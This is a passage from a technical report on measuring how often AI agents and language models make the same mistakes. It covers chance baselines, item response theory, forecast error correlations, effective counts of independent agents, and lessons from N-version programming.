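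The upper limit on accuracy exists because very accurate agents make too few errors to compare. With few items, the bootstrap also becomes biased downward, because some resamples contain no errors by one of the agents and so give a value of zero. The department may therefore need to collect unusually hard projects, and should then say that its result applies to hard projects.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 image classifiers with people and confirmed its main conclusion, that people's errors were more consistent with each other's than with any classifier's. But every classifier's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. A department that ranks pairs of agents by how much their errors overlap will probably have the same difficulty, and should report intervals for the ranking as well as for the individual scores.

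Measuring how often two agents agree when both are wrong takes still more items, because only their joint errors, the items both get wrong, can be used. H and J have 20 joint errors, and their agreement rate of 0.75 has a rough 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.89. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. One of these pairs had only 12 joint errors, too few to establish whether the models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Even on a 1,000-item test, two agents that are each wrong on 5% of items and have an error correlation of 0.5 will make only about 26 joint errors.

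### Kim and colleagues' measurements

Kim and colleagues avoided this shortage by using two public leaderboards, which record the answers of many models to the same questions. One came from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the other from HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford. They also had 20 models rate, from 1 to 10, how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

| Data | Models | Items | Mean agreement when both wrong | Agreement at random |
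|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | 0.42 | 0.127 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 questions with four options | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 résumé-job pairs | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM, agreed on errors more often than they would by chance. Some close matches have an obvious explanation. A Llama model that can process images gave the same wrong answer as the text-only model it was built on for 97% of the questions they both got wrong. However, Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the Google and Writer models that made almost identical errors. Those two models were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions.

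Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Models may also prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options given to 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, beyond overall skill, followed the letters. Most of that pattern came from one very small model, so letter preference probably explains little of the agreement between stronger models.

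For the résumés, Kim and colleagues treated each model's rating minus a human rating as the model's error, then correlated these errors between models. They had human ratings for only 450 of the 1,800 pairs. A typical correlation between models from different companies was about 0.65, but this is hard to interpret because any peculiarity in the human ratings affects both models' errors. If two models and a human rater gave completely unrelated scores with equal variance, the models' errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

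Kim and colleagues ran a regression on each dataset to see which models make similar mistakes. The table shows how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to how often they agree when both are wrong or, for résumés, to the correlation between their errors.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (different companies, average accuracy) | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
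| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | Not tested | Not tested |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| The other more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Extra when both are | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.340 | 0.613 | 0.415 |

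(The starting value for Hugging Face also assumes different architectures. "Accuracy" for résumés means correlation with the human ratings.)

On HELM, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average have a predicted agreement of 0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.74. If both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, the predicted agreement is 0.52. Choosing models from different companies lowers predicted agreement by only 0.02. On Hugging Face, company and architecture matter more than accuracy, perhaps because the site hosts many adapted versions of the same base models. Models of similar size also made more similar errors there.

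The tiny standard errors understate the uncertainty in these coefficients. The Hugging Face regression has 60,726 pairs, but they come from only 349 models, so one unusual model affects 348 pairs. Tieman and Markou address this by resampling models instead of pairs. The regressions also can't show that greater accuracy *causes* more similar errors. Accurate models fail mainly on the hardest questions, so question difficulty may account for much of the agreement.

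### Are better models making more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test how similarity relates to capability. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models from other developers in its group. Comparing models within groups made sense because a large gap in accuracy would have limited how high CAPA could go. The average rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty explained little of the trend.

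This supports Kim and colleagues' result but does not independently replicate it, because both used the same Hugging Face leaderboard. All of the models on it were at least a year and a half old by late 2026.

A newer study covers far fewer models but includes some of the strongest. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels.

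| Models | General pairs: accuracy | General pairs: error correlation | Safety pairs: accuracy | Safety pairs: error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |

The three leading models come from three companies, yet their errors were more correlated than those of the three Gemini models, clearly so on the safety pairs. Across all six, the errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on the general pairs, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. On the safety pairs, the leading models were little more accurate, but their errors remained highly correlated, so accuracy on the tested items cannot fully explain the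 correlation. However, three models are too few to establish a trend.

On the general pairs, the three leading models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. This ratio depends heavily on the models' accuracy. H and J have almost the same error correlation, 0.52, but their 20 joint errors are only 2.2 times the 9 expected. Agents that are each wrong 30% of the time cannot exceed a ratio of 3.3. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses such a ratio for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4, which agreed on wrong statements more often than chance predicts in all three of its datasets. The size of that excess can't be compared with results from a study of less accurate models.

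Models also share errors in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this difference to shared errors, although a majority vote can also score below the best model because the other models are less accurate.

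Newer models also seem to agree more on tasks that have no answer key. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared how models and people read texts, and found that agreement was 0.056 between two 2024 models and 0.178 between two 2026 models. The newer models were also more capable, so the study cannot separate the effect of recency from that of capability. It also does not show that the models made the same mistakes.

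Differences in what agents write may not reveal differences in their errors. Tieman and Markou compared the meaning of 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, then measured the models' shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks, adjusted for chance. Shared errors were almost the same for pairs with the most similar answers (0.141) and pairs with the least similar answers (0.139). They were more closely related to a measure of how much one model's text helps a program compress the other's. With a correction for character frequency, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. This is a correlation across existing models, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves a group's results.

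### When the known answer is wrong or uncertain

All these measures assume the reference answers are correct. If one is wrong, every agent that gets that item right will appear to make the same mistake. This problem matters most when the agents are accurate.

Suppose two agents choose between two options and err independently on 3% of items, but 5% of the items are labeled with the wrong answer. Measured against those labels, each agent is right about 92% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.59. These figures are close to those of the three leading models on the general pairs, so a small share of wrong labels could in principle produce the whole result. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But their models were small and wrong on more than a third of the items, and a few bad labels make little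 difference at that error rate. On the safety pairs, about 24% of the labels would have to be wrong for independent errors to produce the same correlation. That is less plausible, although people disagree about safety.

Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers. Removing these questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so errors in the answer key were not the main reason the models made the same mistakes.

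Forecasters' errors can also be correlated without a shared bias, even when every outcome is recorded correctly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research. But two forecasters who both give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, because they are off by the same amount on each toss. Part of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have predicted. A fair comparison would test people and models on the same questions.

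Before counting a project as a shared mistake, the works department should therefore recheck its audit if several accurate agents chose the same "wrong" cause. It should also recheck a random sample of the other projects, because correcting only the answers that counted against the agents would miss projects where the agents and the audit agreed on the wrong cause.

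## Deciding how much agreement to expect by chance

Agents H and J were both wrong on 20 of 100 projects, while two independent agents with the same accuracy would both be wrong on about 9. The figure of 9 assumes that every project is equally hard. If some are harder than others, even agents with nothing in common will tend to fail on the same ones.

Suppose half of the projects are easy and half are hard. Two agents each get easy projects right 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, and their results on any given project are independent. Each agent is wrong on 30% of projects overall. Both are wrong on 1% of the easy projects (0.1 × 0.1) and 25% of the hard ones (0.5 × 0.5), which averages 13%. If all projects were equally hard, both would be wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Dividing the difference of 0.04 by the variance of each agent's errors, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, gives an error correlation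 of 0.19.

If H and J worked on such a mixture, difficulty would account for 4 of their 11 extra joint errors. A more uneven mixture could account for all 11. Suppose each agent has a two-in-three chance of error on each of 45 projects and never fails on the other 55. Independent agents would then both be wrong on 45 × 4/9 = 20 projects, and each would be wrong alone on 10, as H and J were. With only two agents and no other information about the projects, the department cannot tell shared biases from shared difficulty.

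### A model of ability and difficulty

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how researchers apply it to language models. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, agent *m* has an ability θ(m) and item *i* has an easiness β(i), and

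log-odds that agent *m* gets item *i* right = θ(m) + β(i)

An agent with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item with an easiness of 0, and a 90% chance with an easiness of 2.2. For an agent with an ability of 1, the chances are 73% and 96%. The two-parameter version also multiplies ability by the item's "discrimination", how sharply the item separates strong agents from weak ones. With a discrimination of 2, the stronger agent's chance on the first item rises to 88%, while the weaker agent's stays at 50%.

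To use such a model as a baseline, the department fits it to many agents' answers and predicts each agent's chance of success on each item. It then subtracts each prediction from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlates these residuals between agents. A positive correlation means that two agents succeed and fail together more than expected from their abilities and the items' difficulty. Shared mistakes on easy items count for more. When two agents both fail an item, the product of their residuals is 0.81 if each had a 90% chance of success and 0.25 if each had a 50% chance. In the half-and-half mixture, if H and J each made 5 errors on easy projects and 25 on hard ones, this baseline would lower their correlation from 0.52 to 0.41.

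Jo and colleagues applied this method to the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards, which Kim and colleagues had used to show that models make similar mistakes. They compared four baselines: one that assumed models choose at random among wrong answers, one that used only the models' accuracies, a response model in which all items were equally difficult, and a response model in which difficulty varied. Under the first three, many models had strong positive correlations with each other. When difficulty varied, the correlations shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

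In this analysis, each answer option was a separate item, and a model got a wrong option "right" by not choosing it. A wrong option that most models choose then counts as a difficult item, so the baseline treats some agreement on wrong answers as expected. A department that worries about its agents all naming the same wrong cause may not want this baseline. However, Jo and colleagues got similar results when they treated each whole question as one item.

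### Similar agents can hide their similarity

Nobody can observe difficulty directly, and estimating it from the agents' own answers can hide the similarity the department is looking for. Suppose the department fits a Rasch model to H and J alone. The best fit gives both agents a 0% chance of success on the 20 projects they both got wrong and a 100% chance on the 60 they both got right, so the residuals on those projects are zero. On the other 20, each agent has a predicted 50% chance of success, so one has a residual of +0.5 and the other −0.5. The residuals therefore have a correlation of −1, even though the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.52.

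The same effect is weaker in larger sets. The best-fitting difficulty in a Rasch model makes the agents' residuals on each item sum to zero, so the average residual correlation among *n* agents is about −1/(*n* − 1), however similar they are. That is −0.33 for four agents and −0.014 for 72, the number of models in the HELM analysis. Jo and colleagues used a slightly different curve and penalised extreme values, so this holds only approximately for their results. A mistake that all agents are equally prone to becomes part of the item's difficulty, so the method can detect only that some pairs are more alike than others.

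A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows the problem. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests (groups of decision trees), 15 were neural networks and two were logistic regressions. When they analysed the random forests alone, the residual correlations were little more than noise, and many items appeared to be either very easy or very hard. When they added the other kinds of model, the estimated difficulties became less extreme and the forests looked similar to one another. Likewise, OpenAI's models on HELM looked unrelated when analysed alone, but similar when analysed with other companies' models.

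Adding a wider range of agents can make estimates of item difficulty less accurate. In the last step of the income experiment, Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models, each equally likely to succeed on every item. Such models make the estimated difficulties more even, so some agreement caused by real differences in difficulty is counted as similarity between the real models. The department should estimate difficulty from many agents it could plausibly have used, or from separate evidence, such as engineers' ratings of how complicated each project was.

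### Why a good fit is not enough

A sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any correlation. Jo and colleagues prove this by sorting items into types according to which agents got them right. For H and J there are four types of project, and on each type the baseline gives each agent either a 0% or a 100% chance of success. Neither agent's result can vary within a type, so the two results are independent there, and the frequencies of the four types reproduce the original table exactly. For *m* agents, at most 2^*m* types are needed. Less extreme baselines also tend to leave less correlation unexplained as they become more flexible. When Jo and colleagues gave the models up to 64 kinds of ability instead of one, the residual correlations on both leaderboards shrank towards zero.

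They therefore advise choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds rather than by how well it fits. Analysts should decide which kinds of agreement to count as expected, and justify their choice of models and questions. They should then repeat the analysis with every baseline they consider reasonable. The conclusion is defensible if it stays the same, but if it changes, they should investigate why.

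Jo and colleagues fitted a model with two kinds of ability to the two leaderboards and reached a different conclusion for each. On HELM, the AI models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy, so one kind of ability described the data well. Jo and colleagues did not conclude that the AI models were independent, because the models may be too similar to reveal what they share. They attribute this to HELM containing only closed-source models, although their description of the data also mentions open-weight ones.

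On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that roughly matched their families and contributors, but not their accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. Under a baseline with two abilities, the effects of common origin would therefore count as expected, so Jo and colleagues rejected that baseline and concluded that Hugging Face shows some excess similarity. This supports the finding that related models make similar mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about models with no common origin.

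### Does it matter why agents fail together?

Shared difficulty harms the group's accuracy as much as shared bias does. A majority of three agents from the easy-and-hard example is wrong on 2.8% of the easy projects and 50% of the hard ones, or 26.4% overall. If all projects were equally hard, it would be wrong on 21.6%. Adding more agents removes the errors on easy projects but not those on hard ones, so the majority's error rate never falls below 25%. To predict the group's accuracy, the department needs to count all the agents' joint errors, including those that difficulty explains.

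Numerical estimates have the same problem. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged out the noise between runs, two models' errors on the same Fermi questions correlated at 0.83 on average. A few extreme quantities inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after they also removed the trend with the size of the quantity. They list shared knowledge from similar training text, the wording of the questions, and errors in the answer key as possible causes. Averaging the models' answers does not remove the shared error in any of these cases.

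Joint failures also harm people who face several decision-makers, whatever the cause. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares two hiring markets in which each employer wrongly rejects 20% of suitable candidates. In one market, some candidates are rejected by every employer and have no job, while in the other, every candidate is accepted by at least one employer.

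The cause matters when the department decides what to change. If agents fail because a project file lacks an important invoice, replacing an agent will not help, but adding the invoice might. If they fail because they share a base model, an agent with a different base model may do better. Difficulty also depends on who is trying, since a project that every language model gets wrong could be easy for an engineer who worked on it.

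*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. It found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person, and that changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, in which about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, but each employer there rejected 75% of applicants. If each had rejected only 10%, no more than 10% could have been rejected everywhere, even if all employers had used the same model.

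Universal rejection can also be rare and still much more common than expected by chance. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants and 1% are rejected by all three, that is ten times the 0.1% expected from independent decisions. The 1% measures how many people are harmed, and the ratio indicates whether the employers' mistakes are related.

### Forecasts of yes-or-no events

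Probability forecasts need a different baseline because agents' errors correlate even when their forecasts are unrelated. The error is usually the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the same outcome enters every agent's error.

Suppose half of the events happen, so the outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose also that two agents' forecasts each have a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points) and are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes. Each agent's error then has a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The covariance of the two errors is the variance of the shared outcome, 0.25, so their correlation is 0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86.

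*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes another approach, which treats a forecast as an estimate of the event's "true" probability. Subtracting that probability instead of the outcome would solve the problem, but nobody can observe it, and the paper avoids the concept as controversial.

Real forecasts are usually somewhat informative. Let D be the amount by which an agent's average forecast is higher for events that happened than for events that did not, V the variance of the outcome, and w the variance of the forecasts among events with the same outcome. If two agents have the same D and w, and their forecasts are unrelated once the outcome is given, then

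expected error correlation = (1 − D)²V / [(1 − D)²V + w]

This gives the 0.86 above when D is zero.

This baseline helps to interpret the error correlations in Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which covered three models and 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77, and the paper concludes that the models work like "a single oracle with noise". It does not report the variances needed for an exact baseline, but its other figures show what the baseline could be. The models' average Brier score (the mean squared error of a probability forecast) was 0.175, and they overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 11 percentage points.

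| | Forecasts 30 points higher for events that happened | Forecasts 50 points higher for events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed variance of the outcome, V | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Assumed variance of forecasts with the same outcome, w | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Brier score, including the 11-point bias | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Expected error correlation | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Both sets of assumptions reproduce the models' average Brier score. Almost all of the published correlation of 0.77 comes from the shared outcome under the first set, and about half does under the second. The correlation therefore does not show that the models' forecasts were unusually similar, although they may have been.

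Spiro also checked whether the models had learned some outcomes during training. He removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation stayed about the same, at 0.78. This check does not address the effect of scoring all three models against the same outcomes. On the remaining 414 questions, the models' average Brier score was 0.234, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

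A simple improvement is to correlate the agents' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. The outcome is constant within each group, so it cannot create a correlation. Any remaining correlation could still come from public information that every competent forecaster would use, and the department must decide whether to count that as expected agreement.

The average errors are stronger evidence of a shared bias than the correlation is. The three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 points. Chance variation in the outcomes of 568 questions would typically shift these averages by about 2 points. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing any bias from forecasts before combining them. That would be possible here if the models overestimated the chance of "yes" by similar amounts on new questions.

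We can also separate the sources of each agent's error. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses a statistical model to divide improvements in Brier score into less bias, more information about outcomes, and less noise. Training a model with the Brier score as its reward helped mainly by adding information, while training with a logarithmic score also reduced noise considerably. Two agents with equal Brier scores may therefore have different weaknesses.

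### Comparisons with people

Spiro's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people does not come from these 568 questions. Two people making unrelated forecasts could have an error correlation of 0.86, as in the example, so much of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. The Metaculus community's Brier score of 0.084 does not resolve this, because it measures the accuracy of a combined forecast, not how the individual forecasters' errors were related.

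The shared outcome also affects Spiro's comparison of bias profiles. He calculated the models' average error in each of five subject areas, and did the same for the Metaculus community before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The correlation between the models' profile and the community's was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 after it. But if few of the predicted technologies appear, both models and people seem too optimistic about technology. About three quarters of the questions were from before the launch, so the models' profile probably shares most of its outcomes with the earlier community profile and few with the later one. This could explain much of the drop. Five subject areas are also too few for a reliable correlation.

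Testing people on the same items can reveal similarities between agents that a baseline built only from AI systems would hide. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* mentions a pattern that researchers found in AI predictions but not in human dermatologists' predictions. A baseline fitted only to AI systems could attribute such a pattern to item difficulty, because its data would not show that people find those cases easier.

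Jo and colleagues point out that a human baseline also requires choosing which people to use. Four engineers from one office may share more mistakes than four from different countries. The department should compare its agents with the people who would otherwise do the work, and should compare their errors rather than just their answers. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do, but this is evidence about originality, not shared mistakes.

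### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on what the department wants to know, and it should decide this before it calculates any correlations.

| What the department wants to know | What to compare the agents with |
|---|---|
| How often will the group fail? | Nothing. Use the observed joint errors on representative projects |
| Do the agents fail together more often than their accuracy implies? | Independent agents with the same accuracy |
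| Do they share errors that project difficulty does not explain? | Independent agents with the same abilities, facing the same difficulties, estimated from a wide range of other agents |
| Does a common base model or company make agents more alike? | Unrelated agents of similar ability, with no allowance for common origin in the baseline |
| Would the agents make more similar mistakes than the staff they replace? | Those staff, on the same projects |
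| Do forecasts of yes-or-no events have more in common than the outcome? | Unrelated forecasts, separately for events that happened and events that did not |

The department should publish the number of joint errors along with any excess it calculates, so that someone with a different question can apply another baseline.

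## Counting effectively independent agents and joint failures

Five agents have ten pairwise error correlations and twenty agents have 190, so a summary measure is needed. When the agents' answers are averaged, the natural summary is the *effective number of agents*, the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the actual average. When harm occurs only if every agent fails, the relevant measure is the rate of joint failures, which pairwise correlations do not determine.

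### From the variance of an average to a count

An earlier formula gave the variance of a group's average error as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Writing r for the average correlation, this equals σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of m independent agents has a variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 independent agents. As n grows, the count approaches 1/r, so agents with a correlation of 0.5 can never count as more than two, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten. If errors tend to offset each other, the count can exceed the number of agents. The three agents in the ten-item example whose errors never coincided had correlations of −0.43 and count as 21 independent agents.

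The formula is named after Leslie Kish, a survey statistician. People in one neighbourhood tend to resemble each other, so a pollster learns less from a hundred interviews there than from a hundred spread over a city. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gets the "two" in its title from this formula.

Decision theorists studied the same problem with experts instead of interviews. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* gave a method for combining experts' forecasts that accounts for dependence between them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, then worked out how much dependence reduces precision and value, mainly for errors that follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits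 on that number "remarkably low". The value of each additional source to a decision-maker can also fall quickly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), a note in *Operations Research*, explains the intuition behind the surprisingly low limits.

The Kish formula compares the group with a typical member, not with the best one. Suppose one agent has a typical error of 10% and another 20%, with a correlation of 0.5. The formula counts them as 1.33 agents, which suggests that adding the second agent helps. But their plain average has a typical error of 13.2%, worse than the first agent alone, and the best possible weighting gives the second agent no weight.

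The count is also only as accurate as the correlations used to calculate it. With 100 projects, the interval for the correlation between agents H and J ran from 0.34 to 0.71. If the average correlation among five agents were equally uncertain, their count could range from 1.3 to 2.1. The correlations must also be between errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between AI judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, and derives ceilings on the count of about 2.0 and 1.4. Calculating such correlations from the judges' raw scores would make the ceilings too low, because good judges' scores rise and fall together with the quality of the work.

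### Clusters of similar agents

When the agents have equal variances and equal weights, the formula gives the exact variance of their average, even if some pairs are much more alike than others. But the average correlation is misleading when the department uses it to predict the effect of adding, removing or reweighting agents.

Suppose four of five agents are copies of one model and the fifth is unrelated. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.6 and the count is 1.47. If the department dropped three of the copies, it would have two independent agents and a count of 2. The extra copies lower the count because they give one model 80% of the weight, and in a majority vote that model would decide every case.

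The eigenvalue count divides n by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If all correlations are equal, that eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r and the eigenvalue count equals the Kish count. In the example with four copies, the largest eigenvalue is 4, so the eigenvalue count is 5/4 = 1.25. The eigenvalue count can never exceed the Kish count, because the largest eigenvalue corresponds to the least favourable weighting of the agents, whereas the Kish count weights them equally. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses the eigenvalue count to check whether unequal correlations distort the Kish figure.

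A gap between the two counts suggests that one cluster dominates, but clusters can exist without a gap. For example, if six agents form two groups of three, with identical errors inside each group and unrelated errors across groups, both counts are exactly 2. The average correlation is 0.4, which implies a ceiling of 2.5. That ceiling is too high if equal numbers of copies are added to the two groups, because the count stays at 2 however many are added, and too low if a single unrelated agent is added, because the count rises to 2.58.

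Differences between clusters are usually less extreme. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, measured error correlations among 21 judge configurations. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family, 0.34 across families and 0.36 overall, which gives an effective count of about 2.6 independent judges. At those correlations, ten judges from one family would count as 1.7, and ten from ten different families as 2.5. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new family adds much more than a new prompt for a model already on the panel, though neither adds much to a panel of this size. A 22nd judge from a new family, with a correlation of 0.34 with all the others, would raise the effective count from 2.56 to 2.58.

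The department should therefore look at the whole table of correlations, and calculate separate averages within and between groups of agents that share a base model, before relying on a single count of effectively independent agents.

### Why the count does not cover shared bias

Error correlations don't measure shared bias, so a count of effectively independent agents based on them leaves it out. For example, ten agents that each underprice by 20%, with otherwise independent errors, count as ten independent agents.

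Suppose that each of these agents also varies by 20% around its own bias. The root-mean-square error of their average is then √(20² + 20²/10) = 21%. Five unbiased agents with the same variation and a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.67 independent agents, but their average has an error of 15.5%. A department that chose the set with the higher count would therefore get the larger error.

### How often every agent fails

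Suppose the department has five agents read each bridge inspection, and an engineer follows up if any of them reports a defect. A defect goes unnoticed only if all five miss it. Each agent misses 20% of defects and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.3, so the Kish count is 2.27. If the agents were independent, all five would miss 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03% of defects. The actual rate depends on how the correlation arises, and two simple models give very different answers.

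In a *common-shock* model, something occasionally puts all the agents in the same position. On 30% of defects a single draw decides the result for everyone, and on the rest the agents err independently. (Patel and colleagues relied on this assumption in their formula for votes.) All five fail on

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 6.0%

of defects. The shock might be a missing photograph, without which none of the agents can do better than guess the same way.

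In a *beta-binomial* model, each defect has its own difficulty. A chance of failure, θ, varies from defect to defect according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and the agents err independently once θ is given. The correlation equals the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average error rate. Here, p = 0.2 and r = 0.3 correspond to a beta distribution with parameters a = 0.467 and b = 1.867. The probability that all five fail is the product of (a + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to 4:

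0.20 × 0.44 × 0.57 × 0.65 × 0.71 = 2.3%

Each factor is the chance that one more agent misses a defect, given that all the previous ones missed it. The second factor is 44% in both models because the pairwise correlation determines it. The later factors differ, and the fifth is 71% in the beta-binomial model and 99% in the common-shock model.

| Result | Independent | Common shock | Beta-binomial |
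|---|---|---|---|
| None of five agents fails | 32.8% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| At least three of five fail | 5.8% | 10.1% | 15.0% |
| All five fail | 0.03% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| With ten agents, all ten fail | 0.00001% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The common-shock model predicts more failures for a department that needs at least one agent to notice a defect, but the beta-binomial model predicts more for one that takes a majority vote. Adding agents gradually reduces joint failures if they are caused by varying difficulty, as in the beta-binomial model, but barely affects them if they are caused by a common shock.

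With these error rates and correlations, the share of defects that all five agents miss could be anywhere from 0% to 8.8%. At 8.8%, whenever two agents miss a defect, all five do. At 0%, whenever any agent misses a defect, either it is the only one or exactly four agents miss it.

The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average error rate of 32% and an average correlation of 0.39. With those figures, the common-shock model predicts that all nine will be wrong on 12.7% of items, and the beta-binomial model predicts 4.7%. The actual figure was 5.1%. Both models predict the share of items on which all nine were right almost equally well (28% and 29%, against an actual 29%), so checking only the unanimous successes would not have distinguished them. One panel on one kind of task is not enough to recommend the beta-binomial model in general, and the safest course is to count joint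 failures directly.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs all of them and takes the majority output. Engineers justified the method by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was unlikely. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might do the job, and defined θ(x) as the share whose programs would fail on input x. If two programs come from this population at random, the probability that both fail on the same input is

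average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what independence would give. The programs therefore fail independently, on average over such draws, only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail. Using separate teams does not remove the variance, because it comes from the inputs. The beta-binomial model is the special case in which θ follows a beta distribution.

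In one of their invented examples, every program succeeds on 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the others. The average program fails about 200 times in a million runs. A majority of five programs fails about 2.3 times in a million, but would fail only about once in 12 billion if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs. The correlation between two programs' failures in this example is only about 0.03, so a correlation that looks negligible can make an estimate of rare failures badly wrong.

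Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation coefficient could describe such a system. Inputs on which more than half of the population fails are especially harmful, because a larger panel is more likely to get them wrong. In another of their examples, reliability peaks at seven programs and declines as more are added.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, giving each method its own θ. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. For example, suppose one kind of agent fails on 10% of road projects and 50% of software projects, and another kind does the reverse. If the department has equal numbers of each type of project, two agents of the same kind both fail on 13% of projects, as in the earlier example of easy and hard projects. Two agents of different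 kinds both fail on only 5%, less than the 9% expected if they failed independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

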